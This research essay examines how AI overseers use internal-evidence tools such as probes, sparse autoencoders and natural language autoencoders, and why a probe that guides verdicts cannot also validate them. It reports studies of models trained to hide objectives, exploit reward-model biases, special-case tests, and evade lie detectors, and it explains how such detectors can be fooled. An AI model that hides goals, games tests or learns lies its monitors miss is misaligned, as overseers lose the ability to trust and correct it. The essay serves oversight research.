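The overseer here is whoever sorts the features in step 5, and the features are the tool. The outcome measure is accuracy on the balanced set, which the overseer didn't need to sort the features. So the result is good evidence that the whole procedure worked on this task. The experiment had only one classifier, whereas Marks's problem has two, and he would choose the one with fewer suspicious features.

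The researchers trained the autoencoders on general text, which presumably mentions female professors and male nurses, so the overseer may have had some indirect help from outside the ambiguous set. Marks doubts that this mattered much, because a feature that responds to female pronouns would be recognisable from the ambiguous biographies alone. He accepts that subtler features could be harder to identify. The result doesn't seem to depend on one way of selecting features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task with a different selection method and got similar accuracy from fewer features, in much less computing time.

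A more serious problem is that gender is unusually easy to recognise. Suppose one classifier predicts whether a statement is true, and the other predicts whether smart people would think it's true. Marks expects step 5 to fail completely in this case, because the overseer would have no good way to distinguish a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans". SHIFT would then require the overseer to judge features, which would be as hard as judging the answers.

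He is more hopeful about detecting tampered measurements. Suppose a model has to report whether a diamond is still in a vault. A model that only predicts what the security camera will show has to depend on the camera, and an overseer might be able to see that dependence. The same evidence could also help the overseer check a single answer. If the model seems to be giving one camera suspicious attention, the overseer can look for ways someone might have tampered with that camera.

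### Investigators with and without internal tools

SHIFT depends on the overseer knowing the intended task and finding the irrelevant features. An investigator looking for a hidden aim usually doesn't know what to look for. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how they measure a tool by its uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it.

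Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with human teams. The researchers who prepared the model invented 52 biases of reward models, which are the models that stand in for human raters during training. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 biases and trained it to exploit 47 of them without ever admitting why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models.

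Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

Three of the four teams succeeded. On the best-performing team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the crucial training documents in 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until they found one connected to reward model biases. That feature led them to documents describing the biases.

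Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same sentence worked as well as the internal tool, since both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving badly. The team's success therefore doesn't show that it needed to look inside the model.

The autoencoder did better when the investigation started from a strange answer. Searching the training data for text similar to an omelette recipe containing chocolate turns up other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to include chocolate.

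The team that failed was the only one without the training data, so the game is better evidence for the value of training data than of internal tools. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and points out that a real faulty model may not come with a small set of documents that explains the fault.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. It investigated 56 target models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, two that learned it from documents describing it and two that learned it from example conversations. Within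 each pair, one model had standard training against confessing, and the other had a stronger kind that also penalised confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in each tool condition it had one additional tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

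With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and didn't use the model's internals. In it, an auxiliary model wrote a variety of texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. The average effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Target learned the behaviour from | Training against confessing | Effect of internal tools on success rate |
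|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Standard | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

More information can make an investigator worse because it takes up attention. One tool changed the target's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest. The altered targets often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Its success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

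In other cases, the internal evidence was relevant but the investigator didn't make use of it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the known tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it. Because of this gap, experimenters can't establish a tool's value to an overseer by checking its output themselves. They also can't conclude from a failed run that the output was useless, since a more capable investigator might have understood it.

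Internal tools did help on one target that was quietly opposed to AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that didn't use internals.

These success rates measure how well the investigator finds a behaviour but don't count false accusations. A run counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, and every target has a hidden behaviour to find. An overseer deciding whether a model is safe would also need to recognise when nothing is wrong. The hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect because the researchers instilled them with narrow training. Both *AuditBench* and *Would this change your answer?* raise doubts about whether results on such models carry over to behaviours that arise in other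 ways.

An investigator with an internal tool might do better simply because the tool prompts it to ask better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving the investigator the same ten questions and answers in every condition, with or without the output of internal tools, and then having it predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, prompting alone did at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when the method isolated the features that the decision depended on. A fair baseline gives the overseer without the tool the same number of questions, and preferably the same amount of time.

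### Evidence from the wrong case

An overseer can also be influenced by internal evidence without checking whether it is relevant. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* by sometimes giving an AI auditor evidence from the wrong case. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The internal evidence came from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and included summaries of the words that model was tending to predict at intermediate layers, as well as features with readable labels.

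Yoo generated 600 reports under ten conditions. In one condition, the auditor received the internal evidence for a different passage, in the usual format and without any warning. Reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions against reference briefs they had prepared without seeing any reports. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. For misuse of evidence, a lower score is better.

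| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both of the above | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence from the wrong passage lowered the auditor's correctness by about one point but hardly changed how often it cited evidence. Its reports averaged 10.13 citations with the right evidence and 9.65 with the wrong evidence. It cited 93.2% of the available sparse autoencoder entries when they came from the right passage and 95.9% when they came from the wrong one. An experimenter who judged how well the auditor used the tool by how often it cited evidence would have missed the problem.

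Yoo stresses that 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence were still largely correct about the policy while badly misusing the evidence. A reader who checked only their conclusions would probably have accepted them, and just 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The number is a little less striking than it sounds, because the average misuse score of 5.00 means that all 60 reports got the worst possible mark, so the 39 are just the ones that did well on correctness. The auditor could get the policy right by reading the passage, and cite the internal evidence without relying on it.

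Correct internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task. The passage contains the answer, and reports based on extracts and notes already scored 4.68 out of 5. A small model's internal representations as it reads a regulation are, at best, indirect evidence about what the regulation requires. Combining both kinds of evidence made the reports slightly more useful, but the combined package averaged about 23 items, compared with about 3 for the extracts and notes, so the gain might come from the amount of material. Yoo also tested only one small auditor model and no people. A judge trying to catch a lie may have much less evidence in the text, so a probe's score could have a larger effect, whether or not the score belongs to the right answer.

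### A comparison with four conditions

The 1,000-answer example can illustrate how these comparisons fit together. The overseer now has to say whether each answer is deceptive, and the experimenters mark the verdicts against the stipulated labels. Each score comes with an indication of whether it is above the probe's threshold. The overseer's accuracies are invented:

| Condition | Evidence available | Accuracy |
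|---|---|---|
| No tool | The answers | 65% |
| Real scores | The answers, each with its own score | 85% |
| Mismatched scores | The answers, each with a score from another answer chosen at random | 55% |
| Probe alone | The scores, with the threshold deciding every verdict | 89% |

Given its error rates, the probe correctly classifies 320 deceptive answers and 570 honest ones, which gives its 89% accuracy. An overseer who called every answer honest would score 60%.

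The 20-point difference between the first two conditions supports a claim about the protocol and its tool together, which is that these overseers judged these answers more accurately when they had this probe's scores in this format. The labels have to come from somewhere other than the probe, because an overseer could match the probe's own flags perfectly by copying them. The claim also applies only to the advisor as tested, and might not hold after developers train the advisor on the overseer's verdicts.

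Mismatched scores lower accuracy by 10 points compared with no tool, and this loss measures the harm from trusting scores that the overseers should have ignored. Experimenters need the no-tool condition to measure it. Without that condition, they would find only the 30-point difference between real and mismatched scores, and would overstate the tool's 20-point benefit by half.

Overseers with real scores also do 4 points worse than the probe alone. All of these numbers are what we would expect if overseers followed the probe on a random five-sixths of the answers and used their own judgment on the rest. With real scores, their accuracy would be 5/6 × 89% + 1/6 × 65% = 85%. With mismatched scores, the probe still flags 35% of the answers, but the flags are unrelated to which answers are deceptive. Following them would be right for about 140 of the 400 deceptive answers and 390 of the 600 honest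 ones, or 53% overall. The overseers' accuracy would then be 5/6 × 53% + 1/6 × 65% = 55%.

Under this model, the overseers trust mismatched scores as much as real ones, and they are no more likely to overrule the probe when it is wrong than when it is right. Other kinds of behaviour could produce the same totals, so the experimenters should look at individual verdicts to see how often the overseers overruled the probe and how often they were right to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a higher standard for such assistance, which is that a person and an AI together should outperform either alone. In the example, the probe makes 110 errors, and an overseer who corrected half of them and otherwise followed the probe would reach 94.5% accuracy.

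The best reason to keep an overseer who makes the probe's results worse is that the probe may fail on questions outside the experiment, where nobody has the labels to notice. Losing 4 points could be reasonable if the overseer would recognise such a failure and stop relying on the scores. But the mismatched condition tests exactly that ability, and these overseers failed it.

The experimenters would need a fairly large sample to be confident about the 4-point difference. With 1,000 separate answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points at 95% confidence. With 200 in each, it is between 6 and 7 points, which is too wide to tell whether the overseers or the probe did better.

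A tool can also change accuracy just by making the overseer more or less suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separately measures how well an AI overseer distinguishes correct recommendations from mistaken ones and how readily it rejects recommendations. Showing the overseer a record of the procedure behind a recommendation changed how readily the overseer rejected it, even when the quality of the recommendation stayed the same. These records are text, but a probe's scores could have a similar effect.

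For example, suppose an overseer without a tool catches 60% of the deceptive answers and wrongly rejects 20% of the honest ones. With the tool, these figures become 80% and 40%. Signal detection theory measures the ability to distinguish the two kinds of answer as

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Here d′ is about 1.1 both with and without the tool, so the overseer has become more suspicious but no better at recognising lies. Accuracy on the 1,000 answers falls from 72% to 68%. If 600 of the answers were deceptive instead of 400, the same change would raise accuracy from 68% to 72%, and the tool would seem to help. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by reporting the overseer's true and false positive rates in each condition, along with its accuracy.

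## Why the same evidence cannot both guide the overseer and validate the result

An overseer who relies on a probe will mostly fail where the probe fails. If the experimenters then score the overseer with the same probe, they won't see those failures. Training a model against the probe, or choosing a protocol by its readings, causes further problems, but the basic argument needs neither:

1. A score supports a protocol only if failure would probably have made the score worse.
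2. When an overseer relies on a probe, the lies that get through are mostly lies the probe missed.
3. If the experimenters score the result with the same probe, it misses those lies again.
4. They should therefore expect a good score whether few lies got through or many, so a good score doesn't support the protocol.

The link between failure and the score matters because of how evidence changes a probability. After a good score, the odds that a protocol works are

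odds after = odds before × P(good score if it works) / P(good score if it fails)

If a good score is equally likely in both cases, the odds stay where they were.

A fixed probe gives the same reading on the same activations, so if it misses a lie when guiding the overseer, it will almost certainly miss that lie again when validating the result. The exception is an experiment in which the overseer saw only flags and the experimenters kept the underlying scores. If the threshold was 0.5, the experimenters could lower it to catch a lie that scored 0.45, but they would still miss the lies with the lowest scores. If the overseer saw the scores too, it had the same chance to catch the lie that scored 0.45.

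### The 650 accepted answers

In the 1,000-answer example, the probe flags 320 of the 400 deceptive answers and 30 of the 600 honest ones. If the overseer rejects all 350 flagged answers and accepts the other 650, it accepts the 80 deceptive answers that the probe missed, which are 12.3% of the accepted answers. If the experimenters then run the same probe on the accepted answers, it will flag none of them, no matter how many deceptive answers it missed.

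An answer key would help only partly. In the earlier breakdown, 380 of the 400 deceptive answers and 120 of the 600 honest ones were wrong. If the probe errs equally often on correct and wrong answers, the overseer accepts 190 wrong answers, of which 76 are lies. The experimenters can find all 190 errors with the key, but they were relying on the probe to identify which were lies. Since the probe flags none of them, the experimenters would conclude that all 190 were honest mistakes.

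### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers have long studied this kind of circularity. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of a test helps decide which patients count as having the disease. The test then seems to detect more of the sick patients and clear more of the healthy ones than it really does.

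One study they discuss reported how well a blood test for troponin T predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, and the study defined a heart attack by a raised level of troponin T. (In fairness, the study was mainly about a different blood test.)

In a less obvious example, two cardiologists decided which patients in a study had acute heart failure. They hadn't seen the result of the blood test under evaluation, but they had seen the chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' decisions. An oversight experiment could go wrong in the same way if the experimenters withheld a probe's flags from the overseer but used them to order the answers the overseer read.

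In these medical studies, the standard included the test being evaluated. In the 650-answer example, the verdicts being evaluated are partly based on the standard. Either way, some of the agreement between the standard and what it evaluates is guaranteed. The medical version can also occur in AI research, if researchers treat an overseer's verdicts as the correct labels and use them to test the probe. If the overseer rejected exactly the flagged answers, the probe would appear to have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, when the real rates are 80% and 5%.

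Incorporation bias can also distort comparisons. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker, as a test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the rival test also helped to define which babies had the infection, which gave that test an advantage. If a probe is used to score oversight protocols, a protocol that also uses the probe has the same kind of advantage over one that doesn't.

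Because the direction of the bias is known, a bad result can still be informative. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of X-rays for detecting faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study checked the X-rays against neurosurgeons' diagnoses, but the neurosurgeons had used the X-rays to make those diagnoses, so the study should have overstated how many faults the X-rays detect. The X-rays still missed too many faults, so the researchers could safely conclude that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out a fault.

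The same reasoning applies to the probe. It wrongly flags only 30 honest answers, so if an overseer accepted 100 flagged answers, at least 70 would be lies. The experimenters could count that result against the protocol, even though they couldn't count a score of zero in its favour.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they select part of their data to analyse. Brain scans divide the brain into small volumes called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the voxels that seem to respond to whatever they are studying. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warn against "double dipping", which means using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it.

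They demonstrated the problem with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The participants judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half, which had already been used to select the voxels. The classifier identified the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy.

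The classifier did about as well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. They had selected voxels using both halves of the data, which favoured voxels where the same accidental pattern appeared in both. When they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but the classifier could still identify the category of object about 75% of the time.

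The score in the 650-answer example would still be perfect if the probe flagged answers at random. Suppose it flags 350 of the 1,000 answers this way, and the overseer rejects them. About 260 of the remaining 650 answers are lies, or 40%, the same share as before. The probe flags none of the 650, so the score is perfect even though the probe can't detect lies and the overseer contributed nothing.

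Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend testing on independent data unless researchers can show that the selection doesn't affect the result. This works for brain scans because an accidental pattern in one set of scans is unlikely to recur in another. But a probe's mistakes are often systematic. If it misses fluent lies in one batch of answers, it will probably miss them in the next batch too, and so will an overseer who follows it. Testing the same probe on more answers won't fix this, so the experimenters need a different source of evidence.

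Circular analyses are easy to publish because they make results look cleaner. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in each of 57 brain-imaging papers, out of 134 that five leading journals published in 2008. The distortion may have been small or limited to a side result, so they don't claim that the main findings of all 57 were wrong. The problem seems to have continued after their warning. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a broader kind of circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade.

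### Correcting the score with known error rates

In the 650-answer example, experimenters who know the probe's error rates can correct for the lies it missed. The probe flagged 35% of the original 1,000 answers, and correcting for its error rates gives a total of 400 lies. If the probe catches 80% of lies, it missed 80 of these, and an overseer who followed it accepted all 80.

This estimate is much better than zero, but it comes from the flags the overseer had already used and error rates the experimenters measured elsewhere, not from scoring the accepted answers. Applying the correction to the accepted answers gives (0 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about −7%. The usual error rates no longer apply to these answers because the overseer has removed everything the probe flagged. Among the remaining answers, the probe's true and false positive rates are both zero, so using those rates in the formula gives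 zero divided by zero.

The experimenters also cannot tell if the assumed error rates are wrong. Suppose the advisor lies more fluently than the models in the validation tests, so the probe catches only 60% of its lies, and suppose 545 of the 1,000 answers are lies. The probe flags 327 of them and about 23 honest answers, for the same total of 350. The overseer now accepts 218 lies, about a third of the 650 answers it accepts. Because the number of flags hasn't changed, the experimenters' calculation still gives 80 accepted lies.

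Kriegeskorte and colleagues discuss a similar correction for brain imaging. Researchers could simulate how the selection distorts the results and adjust for it, but the group knew of no published example, and suitable methods had yet to be developed. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews studies in traditional Chinese medicine. The appearance of the tongue was often part of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict, or the studies didn't clearly show otherwise. The reviewers conclude that no adjustment made when pooling the studies can restore the missing independence. Their situation is worse than the one in the example because they don't know how large the bias is. Even when a correction gives the right answer, the experimenters need evidence from outside the experiment to know that it has.

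### Overseers who only partly follow the probe

Real overseers sometimes accept answers that the probe flags, so the probe's score can vary. This weakens the argument, and a calculation shows by how much.

Suppose, as the four-condition example suggested, that overseers follow the probe on a random five-sixths of the answers and use their own judgment on the rest. Suppose also that their own judgment is right 65% of the time, for both lies and honest answers. The table compares them with the same overseers working without the probe, and with a hypothetical debate protocol that doesn't use the probe but lets through only 50 lies.

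| Protocol | Answers accepted | Lies among them | Truly deceptive | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers alone | 530 | 140 | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Overseers with the probe | 630 | 90 | 14.3% | 3.5% |
| Debate without the probe | 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 11.3% |

The probe does help these overseers, cutting the share of lies among accepted answers by almost half, from 26.4% to 14.3%. But the share of accepted answers that the probe flags falls to a seventh of what it was, so an experimenter who used the probe to measure its own benefit would greatly overstate it. The debate protocol works even better, yet the probe flags more than three times as many of its accepted answers as it does for the overseers who use the probe, so an experimenter who compared the two by counting flags would choose the worse one.

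The usual correction barely changes this ranking. It gives the right figures for the two protocols without the probe, but about −2% for the overseers who used it. The probe catches 80% of all lies but only about 21% of the lies these overseers accepted, because they had rejected most of the lies it catches. The correction would work if it used the probe's error rates on accepted answers. But to measure those rates, the experimenters would need to know which accepted answers were lies, and they could then score the overseers without the probe.

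For overseers who use the probe, the flagged share mostly measures how often they overruled it. This can help show whether people use the probe, but not whether overruling it was a mistake. The distortion shrinks as overseers rely on the probe less and disappears if they ignore it altogether, but then they get no benefit from having it.

### A second detector with the same blind spots

The experimenters could instead score the accepted answers with a second detector that the overseer never used. Suppose the overseer again accepts exactly the 650 unflagged answers, and the second detector also catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, it flags on average 64 of the 80 remaining lies and 28.5 of the 570 honest answers, or 14.2% of the accepted answers. Correcting for the second detector's error rates gives 12.3%, the true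 rate of lies among the accepted answers.

Two detectors are independent here if a miss by one on a lie doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, and the same holds for false alarms on honest answers. Two good detectors can meet this condition and still flag many of the same answers, because those answers are lies.

Suppose the second detector catches only 20% of the lies that the first one missed, or 16 of the 80. With the same 28.5 false alarms, it flags 6.8% of the accepted answers. The correction then gives an estimate of about 2.5%, or 16 lies, when the true number is 80. If the two detectors also tend to raise false alarms on the same honest answers, the estimate would fall further and could become negative.

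This wouldn't show up in the detector's overall error rates. It can still catch 80% of all lies if it catches 304 of the 320 that the first probe caught and 16 of the 80 it missed. The two detectors would then agree on 92% of the lies, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The higher agreement is partly a sign that both miss the same lies, but someone who expects good detectors to agree would see it as confirmation.

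Kohn and colleagues describe a medical case with the same pattern. Researchers tested 212 patients with bouts of severe coughing and concluded that 27 had whooping cough. A bacterial culture, the traditional standard, was positive in only 8 of the 27. A newer genetic test was positive in 10, so its true sensitivity was 37%. But it detected 5 of the 8 patients with a positive culture, so its sensitivity would have appeared to be 62.5% if the culture had been the standard. Among the 19 patients the culture missed, it detected only 5, or about 26%. The numbers are small, but Kohn and colleagues say that shared errors are more common than independent ones. Patients with a mild or early form of a disease are often hard for any test to detect.

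Some lies may be hard for any detector to catch, and two detectors may be especially likely to miss the same ones if researchers fitted them to similar examples or if both read the same layer of the model. Using different methods may not prevent this. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector work in quite different ways, but both failed on the model that Cooney and colleagues had prompted to hide its knowledge of the user's gender.

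The best test of a second detector is how well it catches known lies that the first one misses. This test requires many known lies, because if the first detector is a probe that catches 80% of them, it misses only about 20 out of every 100.

### Natural language autoencoders and their built-in check

Some tools for reading a model's internals also check their own output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), for example, describes a model's activations in ordinary English and measures how much information the description preserves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic and used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Researchers have since used NLAs in audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and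 Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor attempts to reproduce the activations from that description alone. Researchers first train both parts on text summaries written by another Claude model, then train them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Anthropic's NLAs reached reconstruction scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

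A good reconstruction shows that the description carries enough information to recover the activations, but the description can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier evidence from a similar system built by Chalnev. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

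Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, shows that the two parts can also share errors. He built small artificial settings in which he knew what every activation contained. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. With the original reconstructor, the reconstruction depended on 53–89% of the statements in these codes, varying by case. With a reconstructor that hadn't been trained alongside the verbaliser, this fell to 8–23%. The reconstruction still depended on the true statements, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

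These were toy models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in theirs. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction. But a paraphrase of a false statement is usually still false, so this test might miss codes of the kind Dingeto found. Anthropic's researchers don't treat reconstruction as proof of accuracy, since their NLAs' descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. Deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so they consider this a weak check on any single claim.

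### How Anthropic checks what the descriptions suggest

The researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test in other ways. Some of these tests are much more independent than others.

In the most convincing case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. The NLA had no influence over what the training data contained, so the guess could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without that data would be a stronger test of whether the data caused the behaviour.

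In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used its own answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features in the activations contribute to an output. The graph supported the account of where 491 came from.

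This check uses a different method but relies on the internals of the same model, so it is only partly independent. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, and the researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test that interpretation, so it leaves open whether the model planned to deceive, which is the question that matters most to an overseer.

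The researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward, although the model's answer didn't. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random change.

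Anyone can observe the resulting behaviour, and the edited words don't mention odd numbers, so the edit probably did more than promote a particular word. But the intervention relies on the reconstructor, which was trained alongside the verbaliser. The effect also depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They acknowledge that they can't observe its true belief, so they varied conditions that should affect it:

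- They compared tests with real use. The NLA measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- They changed the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose when they pushed towards it and fell when they pushed away.
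- They rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise.

The measure could have failed any of these tests, so passing them is real evidence. But all three would probably give similar results if the NLA only detected that a text resembles a test, whether or not the model had concluded that it was in one. The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief, and they warn against reading it as a probability. In one evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model said it was being tested, perhaps because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

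Bazzani and Mossing checked a claim about a model's reasoning against its behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A separate model then read the NLA's description and judged whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. The NLA is not used to determine the correct label, so the test avoids the circularity.

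The results are less encouraging than the case studies. The NLA improved at this task early in training, but further training and the researchers' changes to the method helped little. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs and several other internal methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

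Researchers can also set the correct answer in advance by training a model to behave in a particular way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. They gave an AI investigator different combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's strange behaviour. With an NLA, the investigator could succeed without access to the training data. The researchers know what the model was trained to do, so in principle they can mark the investigator's report without using any internal evidence.

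In practice, the grading wasn't fully separate from the tool. Another Claude model graded the reports, using instructions from an earlier study. The researchers thought these instructions gave too little credit to investigators who had found the root cause through the model's internals, so they added a clause crediting that kind of evidence. They adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports, then used the same instructions for all runs. A report can now succeed by presenting internal evidence in which the model labels its own behaviour as an example of reward-model bias, which a successful NLA description provides.

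The change may well be fair, since an investigator who finds the right cause deserves credit whatever the method. But it introduces some incorporation bias, because the tool's output can count as proof that the tool worked. A grader who saw only each report's conclusion could compare it with the planted cause without knowing which tools the investigator had used.

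## What changes when the overseer's evidence affects training

In the examples so far, the advisor stays the same while the overseer judges it. But developers usually want good verdicts so they can train on them, rewarding the advisor for answers the overseer accepts. If the overseer used a probe to decide, the reward depends partly on the probe. The advisor may then become honest, or it may lie in ways the probe misses. Either way, the error rates researchers measured before training may no longer apply.

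### How a tool becomes a training signal

Suppose again that the overseer rejects the 350 answers the probe flags and accepts the other 650. The developers then train the advisor to give more answers like the accepted ones. This training rewards 570 of the 600 honest answers (95%) but only 80 of the 400 deceptive ones (20%). The advisor can therefore get more reward either by becoming honest, as the developers hope, or by telling only lies like the 80 the probe missed.

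If training produces an advisor that never lies, the probe still wrongly flags 5% of its honest answers, or 50 of the next 1,000. If training instead produces an advisor that still lies 40% of the time but tells only lies the probe misses, the probe flags 30 of its 600 honest answers and none of its 400 lies. Judged by flags, the lying advisor looks slightly better than the honest one. Correcting for the probe's error rates from before training doesn't help, because the formula assumes that the probe still catches 80% of lies. It gives a deception rate of zero for the honest advisor and about −3% for the lying one.

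If people see a probe's score before they rate an answer, their ratings carry information from the probe into training, even if nobody connects the probe to the training software. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out that giving labellers a "deception alarm" amounts to training with a lie detector, though it seems innocuous. They tested what such training does to a model.

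### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has background information, a question about it, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened. They count an answer as deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it. This doesn't establish what the model represents as false, but honest mistakes should be uncommon because the facts are in the model's context.

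The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels. It was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and it read the activations at the end of each answer. They kept these examples out of the rest of the training.
2. They ran the detector on the remaining examples, with different thresholds in different versions of the experiment.
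3. A simulated labeller chose the better answer in each pair. The labelling rule gave a reward of 2 to a lie the detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer, and −1 to a lie the detector caught.
4. They trained the model on the labeller's choices.

The rewards stand for two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer lies when they don't recognise them, while expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. A flag from the detector sends the answer to an expensive labeller. The choices are partly random, and the chance that the labeller prefers the lie is

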